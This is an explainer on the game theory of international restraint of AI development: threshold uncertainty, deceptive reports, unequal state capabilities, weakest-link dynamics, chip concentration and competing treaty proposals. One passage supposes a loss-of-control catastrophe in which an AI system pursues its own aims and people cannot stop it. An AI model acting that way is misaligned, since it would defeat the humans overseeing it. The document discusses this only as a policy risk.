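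In the five-state game, for example, each state loses 3 by holding back and 10 if the disaster happens, and the threshold is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4. If three states are already holding back, a fourth gains 7 by holding back when the threshold is 4 and loses 3 when it is not. If the fourth state does not know the threshold, it holds back, for an average gain of one third. If it knows the threshold, it holds back only when the threshold is 4, for an average gain of seven thirds. Knowing the threshold is worth 2 on average because the state avoids losing 3 in two cases out of three.

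The limit is not very restrictive for states, since restraint may be extremely expensive. The more serious problem is that V measures only what information is worth to the buyer. In this example, the fourth state would pay up to 2 to learn whether it could safely stay out, but this would not make the other states any safer.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues then simulated a population of 100, again in groups of eight and with cooperation costing a tenth of a member's wealth. When learning the threshold cost a hundredth of that wealth, the option to buy this information raised the success rate at almost every level of risk. When the information cost as much as cooperating, the option lowered the success rate. Depending on their type, the simulated buyers cooperate either only if the threshold is at least four or only if it is below four. These crude rules ignore whether a buyer's own cooperation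 is pivotal, so buyers earn less than they could with the same information.

### Leaving the research to others

If one member's discovery reaches the whole group, the others have no reason to pay for it again. Each would rather somebody else did the research, so the group can end up with none. Fernández Domingos and colleagues compare this to the volunteer's dilemma, in which one person's effort is enough for everyone but each person hopes someone else will make it.

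Sharing information still helped the groups in the simulations. It allowed cooperation to take hold at lower levels of risk, because one informed member could guide everyone willing to act on the information. Members who bought information earned less than those who relied on them when the risk was low, but they could earn more when it was high, because members who waited for others sometimes learned nothing and then failed to cooperate when it mattered.

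When information could travel further, through a network of neighbours, success rates generally rose a little more. But under some distributions of the threshold, far fewer members bought information for themselves, which made the population easier to mislead.

### False reports and idle guesses

Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied deception by adding sources that never cooperated and always reported a threshold of zero, meaning that no restraint was necessary. Five such sources among 100 members lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points on a network where everyone had the same number of neighbours. With 20 sources, in a population where high thresholds were likely, the success rate fell from 81 to 12 percent.

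Twenty members who refused to cooperate but sent no messages lowered the success rate from 81 to 41 percent, so part of the damage came from refusal alone. The false reports account for the further fall to 12 percent. False sources did the most harm in the best-connected positions of an uneven network, where five of them reduced the success rate from 27 to 2 percent.

The false reports misled only members who relied on what others told them. Buyers knew the true threshold and passed it on, which limited how far false reports spread. False information reached 35 percent of the population when fewer than 5 percent were buyers, but only 6 percent when more than 15 percent were. Random errors in passing on the threshold did little harm, since some made it seem too high and others too low.

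A report of zero is damaging because a member who believes it has no reason to cooperate. A false report that the threshold is out of reach should have the same effect on a member who cares only about being pivotal, though the simulations did not include such a report. The success rate recovered after the false sources were gone, but the simulated members had no memory of being deceived. Governments that remember being deceived might take longer to trust the next report.

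Sharing honest guesses can also do harm. *Sharing information and threshold ambiguity in public bads prevention* (Tawhidul, Tanaka and Kotani, 2024) reports an experiment with 400 Japanese students that closely resembles the five-state game. Each of five players could take 60 points or forgo them. If at least three held back, all five received another 185 points, so the cost-to-stake ratio was about 0.32. In other versions, the number who had to hold back was between two and four, or between one and five, and the players did not know the odds. Some of them first had to guess the threshold, and everyone's guesses then appeared anonymously on a screen.

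| | Three must hold back | Two to four | One to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices to hold back, no guesses shared | 42.0 percent | 32.3 percent | 44.3 percent |
| Choices to hold back, guesses shared | – | 21.5 percent | 33.7 percent |

Sharing guesses about the threshold lowered restraint by about 11 percentage points in both versions. No player had any evidence about the threshold, so the guesses could not have made anyone better informed. They may have drawn attention to how little anyone knew, or given some players an excuse to assume that others would do enough. Communication usually helps in experiments of this kind, but players in those experiments tend to talk about what they intend to do, which they know.

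The top row also shows how loosely behaviour follows the theory. At a cost-to-stake ratio close to 0.3, McBride's model predicts the least restraint when the range is widest, but these students held back slightly more often with the widest range than when they knew the threshold.

### When the truth weakens restraint

Accurate information can also weaken an agreement. In the bottom row of McBride's table, where restraint costs each state 1.5, all five hold back when the threshold may be any number from one to five, and together they lose 7.5. If they then learn that the threshold is three, two of them no longer have to take part. If they agree on which two, the total loss falls to 4.5. If they cannot agree, then in the better of the equilibria where all states behave alike, each holds back with a probability of about 0.8. The chance of disaster rises from zero to about 6 percent, and each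 state's expected loss rises from 1.5 to nearly 1.8.

Learning that the threshold is high can do harm by discouraging people from contributing. Students in Groningen who bought signals privately most often planned to give nothing if the signal was high. This plan succeeds 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when two uninformed players give 5 units each, although it earns players slightly more on average because they waste less. Knowing for certain that everyone had to contribute did not ensure success either. In practice games with a known threshold, Stangenberg and Xu's pairs succeeded 94 percent of the time when they needed 10 units and only 37 percent of the time when they needed all 20.

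Sakamoto (2015), in *Public bads, heterogeneous beliefs, and the value of information*, shows more generally that new information can worsen free-riding even when it is more accurate than people's earlier beliefs. If those beliefs differ widely, less precise information can leave everyone better off. Some people may be restraining themselves because they overestimate the danger, and learning the truth removes that reason.

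The same can happen when people learn about the size of the risk instead of the threshold. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, model agents who give up some of their payoff to observe the risk and cooperate only if it exceeds the level they tolerate. Adding these agents to a population raises cooperation when this sacrifice is small and they tolerate little risk, but lowers it when they tolerate more.

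Some experimental evidence supports these concerns. Stangenberg and Xu cite a study by Aksoy and Krasteva in which learning the return on contributions raised giving in less generous groups and lowered it in more generous ones. They also cite a study by Deb and colleagues in which giving players the option to buy information about a threshold reduced contributions, partly because players drew the wrong conclusions from what they learned.

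Whether learning the threshold helps therefore depends on whether uncertainty was preventing cooperation or sustaining it. If restraint costs each of the five states 3 instead of 1.5, learning that the threshold is three makes an agreement possible for the first time. At a cost of 1.5, learning this gives two states a reason to leave a working agreement.

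## What if it matters which states join, and not only how many?

Knowing that exactly three of the five states must hold back would help them little unless any three would do. One state may have most of the computing power and researchers needed to build a dangerous AI system, while another has hardly any. Restraint by three minor developers might then barely lower the risk, while restraint by the two leaders might almost remove it.

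To allow for this, give each state i a share wᵢ of the world's capability to cause the harm. The coverage, S, is the total share of the states that hold back, and they avert the harm if S reaches a required share, T. Chen, Tao and Yu (2021), in *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions*, study a game of this kind in which everyone knows T. A participant is pivotal there only if the total falls short of T without it and reaches T with it. When nobody knows T, a state that holds back is pivotal with probability

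Pr(S − wᵢ < T ≤ S).

As with identical states, it holds back if this probability is at least c/v.

### Six unequal states

Suppose six states hold 40, 30, 10, 10, 5 and 5 percent of the dangerous capability, and they know that restraint by states holding 70 percent would avert the harm. These shares are illustrative, not estimates for AI. The two largest states could avert the harm by themselves, but so could the largest together with the four smallest, so the number needed is two or five, depending on which states join. Only the largest state must join, because the other five hold just 60 percent. Bolle (2014), in *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games*, calls such a player irreplaceable.

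Now suppose the required share is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 100 percent. The table shows how likely each state's restraint is to be pivotal, given what the others do.

| State's share | All six hold back | The two smallest stay out | The four smallest stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 30 percent | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 percent | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 percent | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

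For a state that stays out, the figure is the chance that joining would be pivotal.

Suppose each state loses 10 in a disaster and 2.5 by holding back, so that c/v is 0.25. The two smallest states leave, because holding back would reduce each one's expected loss from disaster by only 1.7. The other four stay and cover 90 percent, which leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster. The total expected loss is 30, compared with 15 if all six held back. Each of the two smallest states gains about 0.8 by leaving and adds 8.3 to the combined expected loss of the other five.

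If restraint costs 3.5 instead, the states with 10 percent leave too, because their restraint saves them only 3.3. Coverage falls to 70 percent, the bottom of the range, where disaster is practically certain. The two largest states then have no reason to restrain themselves either, although each was certain to be pivotal while all six took part. The agreement collapses because four states with less than a third of the capability between them left, and the total loss is 60, compared with 21 under full restraint.

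The unequal shares cause this. If each of the six states held a sixth of the capability, each would have a five-in-nine chance of being pivotal when all the others held back, and full restraint would be an equilibrium at either cost. Bolle sees the same weakness in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had to be ratified by states with 55 percent of certain emissions. Small countries were so unlikely to be decisive that they had little reason to take part.

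A known requirement of 100 percent would also sustain restraint among the six states. As in the Stag Hunt, each state, even those with 5 percent, would be pivotal as long as the others held back. This requirement is probably higher than the one the states face under uncertainty, but it would be easier to meet.

### Do small states pay as much as large ones?

The example gives every state the same cost, which is a strong assumption. A state with 5 percent of the capability may have less to give up than one with 40 percent. If costs were proportional to shares and still totaled 15 or 21, all six states would hold back in both cases. The states with 5 percent would each give up about 0.8 or 1.1 to save 1.7.

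If the cost of restraint is proportional to capability, the largest state becomes the hardest to keep. At a cost of 0.3 per percentage point of capability, the smaller states still gain by holding back, but the largest would give up 12 to avoid a loss of 10. It leaves, and the others cannot reach 70 percent without it. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a project needs 10 units and four players can contribute 2, 2, 2 and 9. The project cannot succeed without the player with 9 units, but that player gets back only half of the total contributed, which is at most 7.5, so it stays out and the project fails.

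Real costs probably lie between equal and proportional. A small state may give up less technology, but the costs of inspections and monitoring do not shrink with its share. In *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team proposes an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The team expects smaller countries to be the most hesitant to join, because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies, so it suggests that wealthier members share the cost.

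Payments of this kind could prevent the collapse in the earlier example. When restraint costs every state 3.5, each state with 5 percent needs a little over 1.8 to be willing to stay, and each state with 10 percent needs about 0.2. If the two largest states split the total of 4 equally, each loses 5.5 instead of 10. They would have to agree on who pays and make the payments conditional on continued restraint.

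### When nobody knows whose restraint counts

States may also be unsure of the shares themselves. A government may have a secret project, or a line of research that looks minor may turn out to be the dangerous one. Suppose only one of the original five states could cause the catastrophe, and nobody knows which. Each state then has a one-in-five chance of being pivotal, whatever the others do. That is the same chance as when the threshold could be any number from one to five. So at the original cost of 3, no state holds back, even though everybody knows that the right state's restraint would be enough on its own.

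If two of the five states are dangerous and both must hold back, a state's chance of being pivotal is two in five when all the others take part. Its restraint then saves it 4 on average, more than it costs. But the chance falls by one in ten for every other state that stays out, since that state might be the other dangerous one. Promises from other states therefore matter again, unlike when only one state is dangerous. Each state's restraint depends more on trusting all the others as the number of dangerous states rises.

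### One unrestrained party is enough

This dependence is greatest in a weakest-link problem, where the least restrained party determines the outcome for all. Carlsson and colleagues mention airport security and contagious disease as examples. A hijacker needs only one careless airport, however careful the others are. AI would also be a weakest-link problem if any one developer that went ahead could cause a global catastrophe.

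In such a problem, a party's best reply is to match the lowest contribution among the others, according to *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025). The usual free-riding doesn't occur, because nobody can gain by doing less while others make up the difference. But a state that restrains itself while another does not gives something up and gets nothing in return.

Bolle's calculations show how much it can help when everyone is needed. He considers six identical players who each pay 1 to contribute and gain 2.8 if the project succeeds. They all follow the same strategy because they cannot settle on who will contribute. If three or four contributors are needed, nobody contributes, because each player has too much reason to think the others will either succeed without them or fail anyway. If five are needed, the players succeed 85 percent of the time, and if all six are needed, the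 better equilibrium is for everyone to contribute.

That better equilibrium requires each player to be confident in all the others. If each of five other states has an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, there is a 59 percent chance that all five will. Restraint is then worthwhile for the sixth state if it gives up less than 59 percent of what it would lose in a disaster. With nineteen other states, each just as reliable, the figure is only 14 percent. A weakest-link agreement may thus be fairly robust among a few states but require almost perfect trust among many.

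### What one bad apple did in Vienna

Carlsson and colleagues tested whether threshold uncertainty does more harm in a weakest-link problem than when contributions add up. They recruited 580 students in Vienna and modelled their game on Barrett and Dannenberg's. Each of the ten players in a group again had ten cheap tokens and ten expensive ones. The payoffs were also the same, except that an expensive token cost €0.50 instead of €1.

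In three of the six versions, the group's total had to reach a group threshold, while in the other three every player's own contribution had to reach an individual threshold. Carlsson and colleagues set the individual thresholds at a tenth of the group thresholds so that equal contributions would give similar chances of success under both rules. The students first played without communicating. They then joined new groups, without having learned any results, and played again after proposing a group total and pledging their own contributions. The table shows the average chance of success in the second round.

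| | Threshold known | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player must give | 15 | 14 to 16 | 10 to 20 |
| Chance of success | 90 percent | 46 percent | 15 percent |
| The group must give in total | 150 | 140 to 160 | 100 to 200 |
| Chance of success | 60 percent | 74 percent | 50 percent |

Uncertainty did far more harm in the weakest-link problem. Both falls in the upper half of the table are statistically significant, but none of the differences in the lower half are. Each version had ten groups, except the weakest-link version with the narrow range, which had eight.

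The models give the opposite result. Suppose the threshold for each player in a weakest-link game may be anything from 10 to 20, and everyone is giving 20. A player who gives one token less saves €0.45 but raises the chance of disaster from zero to one in eleven, an expected loss of €1.36. When contributions add up and the threshold may be anything from 100 to 200, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the expected loss from giving one token less is only about €0.15. Full restraint is therefore an equilibrium in the weakest-link game but not when contributions add up. The weakest-link game has an equilibrium at every contribution from 10 to 20, as well as at zero.

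Having so many equilibria may be part of the trouble, because players who know the threshold know which contribution to choose. When the threshold was 15, 99 percent of players gave at least 15 tokens. When it could be anywhere from 10 to 20, the average contribution hardly changed, but 17 percent gave fewer than 15 and 5 percent gave nothing. If one player in twenty gives nothing and players are grouped at random, 40 percent of groups of ten will include at least one such player and fail. In the experiment, 40 percent of the groups were certain to fail because somebody had given fewer than 10 tokens.

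Players were no more reliable when contributions added up than in the weakest-link game. With the wide range, 32 percent gave fewer than 15 tokens, but another 25 percent gave all 20 and made up for them. In the weakest-link game, giving all 20 could not make up for another player's low contribution.

Communication was also most valuable in the weakest-link game with a known threshold, where it raised the success rate from 30 to 90 percent. With the wide range, it raised the rate only from 2 to 15 percent. To try to remove the danger, 35 percent of players pledged all 20 tokens, although only 23 percent had given that many in the round without communication. A few low contributions were enough to make a group fail, even though average contributions were close to average pledges in every version.

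### A disagreement with Barrett and Dannenberg

The results in the lower half of the table are surprising because none of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups avoided catastrophe with either of these ranges. Carlsson and colleagues think the difference may lie in the pledges, which their own players mostly kept. Barrett and Dannenberg's students may have learned in their practice rounds that people broke their pledges. Carlsson and colleagues say they cannot be sure.

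The lower price of expensive tokens in Vienna may also explain some of the difference. Under Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, it raises the dividing line from 15.8 tokens to about 33. The range from 140 to 160 is 20 tokens wide, which is above the line at the old price and below it at the new one, so the two results for this range do not conflict with the model or with each other.

The range from 100 to 200 is well outside the line at both prices, and here the model's prediction fails in the Vienna experiment. But the lower price also made contributing less wasteful. Each expensive token in Vienna returned a total of €0.50 to the ten players, exactly what it cost, so a player who gave all 20 tokens did not make the group poorer even if the contribution did not help avert the disaster. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, each such token cost the group a net €0.50. The Vienna result therefore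 shows that the total collapse in the earlier experiments was not inevitable, but it does not show that uncertainty is harmless when contributions add up.

The weakest-link result is limited because all the players were identical, and because a group of three is much less likely than a group of ten to contain a player who gives nothing. States differ in how much restraint they would choose on their own, so the least willing state may limit how much the others restrain themselves. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) finds that identical players in such a problem do not need an agreement to coordinate their policies. Unequal players do need one, but their agreements fail unless some players can compensate others. With compensation, inequality can make cooperation easier.

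### Not knowing which problem it is

States that want to restrain AI may not know whether their contributions add up or whether a single holdout would undo them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that contributions may combine differently in different parts of AI safety. Safety standards may need contributions from many countries, while unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Some technical problems may need only a single breakthrough that everyone could then use.

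Policy can also change which states need to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that one reckless project outside an agreement could cancel out every member's restraint, a weakest-link problem. But it argues that a coalition that controlled the supply of advanced chips could prevent such a project. The coalition would then need the states that lead in AI or control that supply, and the team names the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands. A proposal by eva b on the forum LessWrong instead begins with middle powers, which would use trade restrictions to press others to join.

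Whether controlling chips is enough may depend on when states act. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe that their proposed limits on training and research would be technically sufficient if states adopted them today, but that advances in AI could weaken them. If dangerous systems become possible with far fewer chips, a problem that a few states could have solved may become one in which every state's participation matters.

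The six-state example can show what this doubt does to incentives. Let restraint cost every state 2.5 again, and suppose that there is a 30 percent chance that the problem is a weakest-link one, in which all six must hold back. Otherwise, the required share lies between 70 and 100 percent as before. If the other five hold back, a state with 5 percent is now pivotal with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 1/6 ≈ 0.42.

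Its restraint saves it 4.2, so it no longer leaves. All six states hold back, and they would even if the burden of restraint were 3.5. The mere possibility that everyone is needed gives the smallest states a reason to stay.

But the agreement is also now more fragile. If one state with 5 percent refuses to join, restraint is useless in the weakest-link case, so the others have only a 70 percent chance that their restraint helps. A state with 10 percent then saves 2.3 by restraining itself instead of 3.3, slightly less than the restraint costs. Both of these states leave, along with the other small one, and the two largest follow. Without the fear of a weakest link, four states would have continued.

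If the chance of a weakest-link problem is between 10 and 25 percent, the smallest states have enough reason to stay, and the four larger ones would keep restraining themselves even if a small one refused. Above 25 percent, one refusal ends all restraint. A state that takes the danger seriously would not want to cause this, since it would lose 10 to save 2.5. The refusal is more likely to come from a government that does not believe in the danger or expects the others to continue their restraint anyway.

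States may also disagree about which problem they face. Suppose the two smallest are sure that contributions add up, while the other four are sure that one holdout is enough to cause the disaster. The small states leave because they think their restraint hardly matters, and the others then give up because they think restraint is now pointless. If all six had shared either belief, at least four would have exercised restraint. The four larger states could prevent the collapse by paying each small state a little over 0.8 to stay, without persuading it that its restraint matters.

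## How many states would have to restrain AI, and why is the number disputed?

The shares in the six-state example were invented. Researchers have estimated some of the real ones, but their estimates do not settle how many states would have to restrain AI. One state has most of the computing power, two have nearly all the leading developers, and a company in Taiwan makes almost all the best chips. People who accept these facts can still disagree about the number of states needed, because they expect the technology to spread at different speeds, or have different harms and different kinds of restraint in mind.

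### Who could build a frontier system now?

Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, so the location of those chips is a natural first measure of how many states would have to take part. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18 percent is spread across the rest of the world.

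China's share of the world's AI computing power is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing power. The middle estimate is about a third of China's total, which would be about 2 million, or a tenth of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives for the whole world. These figures are consistent, but they may miss some of the computing power Chinese developers can use. Epoch AI notes that its smuggling estimate excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in its own comparison as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque.

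If computing power were the right measure, the United States alone could meet the 70 percent requirement from the six-state example. But Chinese developers are much closer to the frontier than their share of the chips suggests. In July 2026 the start-up Moonshot AI announced a model called Kimi-K3 and published its results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 19 benchmarks on which Kimi-K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Companies choose which results to publish, so the comparison probably overstates Kimi-K3's relative performance, but the model is unlikely to be far behind.

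One reason is that a large training run needs only a small part of the world's chips. An H100 can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so 100,000 of them, half a percent of the world total, would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is more than 200 times as many as Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. Several other countries may therefore have enough chips for a frontier system, or could soon buy them. So far, though, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

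It is also unclear which country each chip should be counted under. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. Some of their data centres are abroad, where the host country and the United States might each be able to stop a dangerous project.

Chip production is more concentrated than chip ownership. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI (2026) reports, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60 percent of total computing power. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The think tank IFP attributes this weakness to American and allied export controls on chipmaking equipment. Taiwan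 and the Netherlands could therefore do a great deal to restrain others, even though they are minor AI developers whose own restraint would change little.

### How fast does the group grow?

A state that cannot build a dangerous system today may be able to in a few years, even if it buys no more chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a system of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. The table applies this rate to a hypothetical capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today. Costs are for buying the chips at 2025 prices.

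| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 11,600 | $360 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 | $40 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 140 | $4.5 million |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 16 | $0.5 million |

In the top row, perhaps a few dozen governments and companies could afford to try, while in the bottom row even a small company could. In that case, an agreement among the few parties that matter today would cover only a fraction of those able to cause the harm.

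The trend is an average and may not continue. Progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Progress could also slow, particularly if the leading developers stopped, since much of the research depends on their computing power. Besides getting chips, a state has to learn the better methods and find people who can use them.

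Meanwhile, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If a country's computing power grew at that rate, and the number of operations needed fell by two-thirds each year, a country that now has a fiftieth of the computing power it needs would have enough in about two years.

The cost of using AI is falling even faster. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was dropping about 13-fold a year. This figure measures what users pay to run an already trained model, so it is little evidence of how many states could train one. It is more relevant to misuse, because a criminal or a small government may only need to run a capable model.

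Many of them can do so without permission, because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Estimates of how far these lag behind the best closed models vary with the test:

| Estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
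| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The cyber estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. Private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train their models on questions they have not seen. All of these lags are under a year. But downloading a model does not give a state the ability to build the next one. Open weights quickly increase the number of parties who can misuse AI, but they more slowly increase the number who could create a system beyond anyone's control.

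Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are times to reach the present frontier, and nobody knows how far beyond it the danger begins. Restraint by the two states would be enough for only a couple of years if the danger is close to the frontier. It may be enough for longer if the danger is further off, but the agreement would also have to last longer.

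### Halt, cap or safety standards?

The number of states needed also depends on what they would be agreeing to. The strictest option is a halt. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues of MIRI's Technical Governance Team would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each took at least four times as many operations to train as the cap allows, so the draft would in practice halt new frontier systems, though people could keep using existing ones.

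Scher and colleagues set the cap this low because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. They are as uncertain about how much restraint is needed as about how many states must take part. Like Barrett and Dannenberg's countries inside the dividing line, they aim for the safe end of the range. A higher cap would restrict participants less and might be just as safe, but nobody can check that in advance.

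A cap alone would not last. If research continued, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train such a system without approval. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks. Scher and colleagues call this ban regrettable but necessary. It makes the agreement harder to verify because a research team is much easier to hide than a data centre. However, they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

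The number of states also depends on how long the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they plan for one lasting decades. A five-year halt might need to include only the states that could build a dangerous system in that time, while a longer one needs to include every state that could do so within decades, unless the ban on research stops the methods from improving.

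Safety standards are the least demanding option. Developers would continue to build more capable systems but would have to test them, submit to audits and fix any problems found. If these precautions are enough to keep a powerful system under control, only the few developers at the frontier need to adopt them at first, and others can follow as they catch up. Scher and colleagues reject this approach because they believe nobody, including regulators, knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably do what people want. If they are right, the disaster happens even if every state adopts the standards. People who disagree about how hard AI is to control will therefore also disagree about how many states are needed, and data on chips cannot resolve that disagreement.

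### Loss of control and misuse

So far we have treated the harm as a single catastrophe, but people who call for restraint worry about several. One is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own aims and people can't stop it. Only someone who can build such a system can cause this, so the states that matter are those that have frontier developers or may soon have them. Chip controls work relatively well here because training such a system takes thousands of chips.

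In a misuse catastrophe, someone uses AI to, for example, attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI safety institute found the best open-weight models to be four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Users can remove the guardrails from open-weight models. Preventing misuse through developers' restraint is therefore a weakest-link problem, because it fails if any one developer publishes a sufficiently dangerous model. After that, restraint by developers can't help much, because nobody can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that once a system that could cause a catastrophe exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones.

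A smaller coalition may still do some good against misuse. If the leading developers withhold a dangerous capability for six months, defenders can use that time to fix the weaknesses it could exploit. Harm from misuse may also be a matter of degree, so that each act of restraint reduces it a little. Models in which the outcome depends on a single threshold fit loss of control better than misuse.

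AI could also start or escalate a war. The states that matter most for this danger are those with powerful armed forces, and an agreement between two of them can be useful even if no one else joins. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement in an interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement could lower the risk of a war between the United States and China, but it does nothing about AI systems that companies in either country might lose control of.

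### Who would have to join?

The main proposals differ in whom they start with and in how they would treat states that refuse.

| | Who has to join | Why that might be enough | What happens to holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | The two leaders can attract most other states and block the rest | No chips or chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, then disruption of their projects |
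| US–China agreements | The United States and China | They lead in AI and are each other's main rivals | Nothing announced |
| Middle-power coalition | Middle powers first, the leaders later | Members can put economic pressure on the leaders | Trade restrictions |
| Universal treaty | Every state | No developer is outside the rules | The treaty depends on there being none |

Scher and colleagues say a halt must cover all countries, but not that every country must agree to it. They believe a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in most others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and could suppress development elsewhere. So perhaps only those two states and the ones that control the chip supply would have to volunteer, although all states would have to hold back. Much of the dispute over numbers comes from confusing how many states must volunteer with how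 many must hold back.

The argument also depends on the two leaders being worried enough to impose sanctions on their friends and, if necessary, to take more drastic action against a determined holdout. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was concerned enough even to stop its own developers. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions in stages.

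An agreement limited to the United States and China would be simpler to negotiate and verify. It would cover nearly all current frontier development and about 82 percent of AI computing power, if chips are counted by the country where they are located. But other countries would reach the frontier within a couple of years if nothing restrained them. A bilateral halt might still be worth having if the two countries used those years to recruit more members or make AI safer.

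Middle powers would barely slow AI down by halting their own development, because all the countries other than the United States and China together have only about 18 percent of the computing power. The proposal by eva b instead relies on putting pressure on the United States and China. A coalition of middle powers would be far stronger with Taiwan and the Netherlands, because the two leaders depend on their exports. It is uncertain whether Taiwan and the Netherlands would use this power, since Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and the United States could retaliate against any country that cut off its chip supply. The coalition's best chance may be to act when one of the leaders already partly wants to stop.

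A universal treaty removes any doubt about which states are needed, but only by requiring all of them. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement sets conditions for lifting the ban but does not specify how many states must accept the ban. Experience with nuclear weapons suggests that some states would refuse. Almost every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never have, and all three have nuclear weapons. Entry-into-force clauses let a treaty take effect only once enough states have ratified it. If such a clause required every state to ratify, a single refusal would keep the treaty from taking effect.

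### What if the number is zero, one or out of reach?

All these proposals assume that a catastrophe threatens and that restraint could prevent it. Many experts doubt that a catastrophe threatens. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They think trying to stop its spread would concentrate power and leave society less able to cope with accidents and attacks. If they are right about the danger, the participation threshold is zero, and a halt would sacrifice a great deal without preventing a catastrophe.

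The survey evidence is inconclusive. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower probability, though not necessarily a negligible one. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so the answers may have changed in either direction.

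Others accept the danger but doubt that any realistic coalition could remove it. Smuggling is good evidence for this view. The United States has tried hard to keep its best chips out of China, but smuggled chips may still make up a third of China's computing power. Trade data also suggest that about $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. A coalition that agreed to halt AI would have to find chips in many more countries, uncover secret laboratories and prevent discoveries that let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to predict how well their measures would work.

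However, export controls failed only in part. China still has about a seventh as much computing power as the United States, and Huawei's largest known AI projects are small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX. Chinese companies also had their government's support in getting around the controls, whereas under a joint agreement Beijing would help enforce them. The smuggling is therefore better evidence about a coalition that excludes China than about one that includes it.

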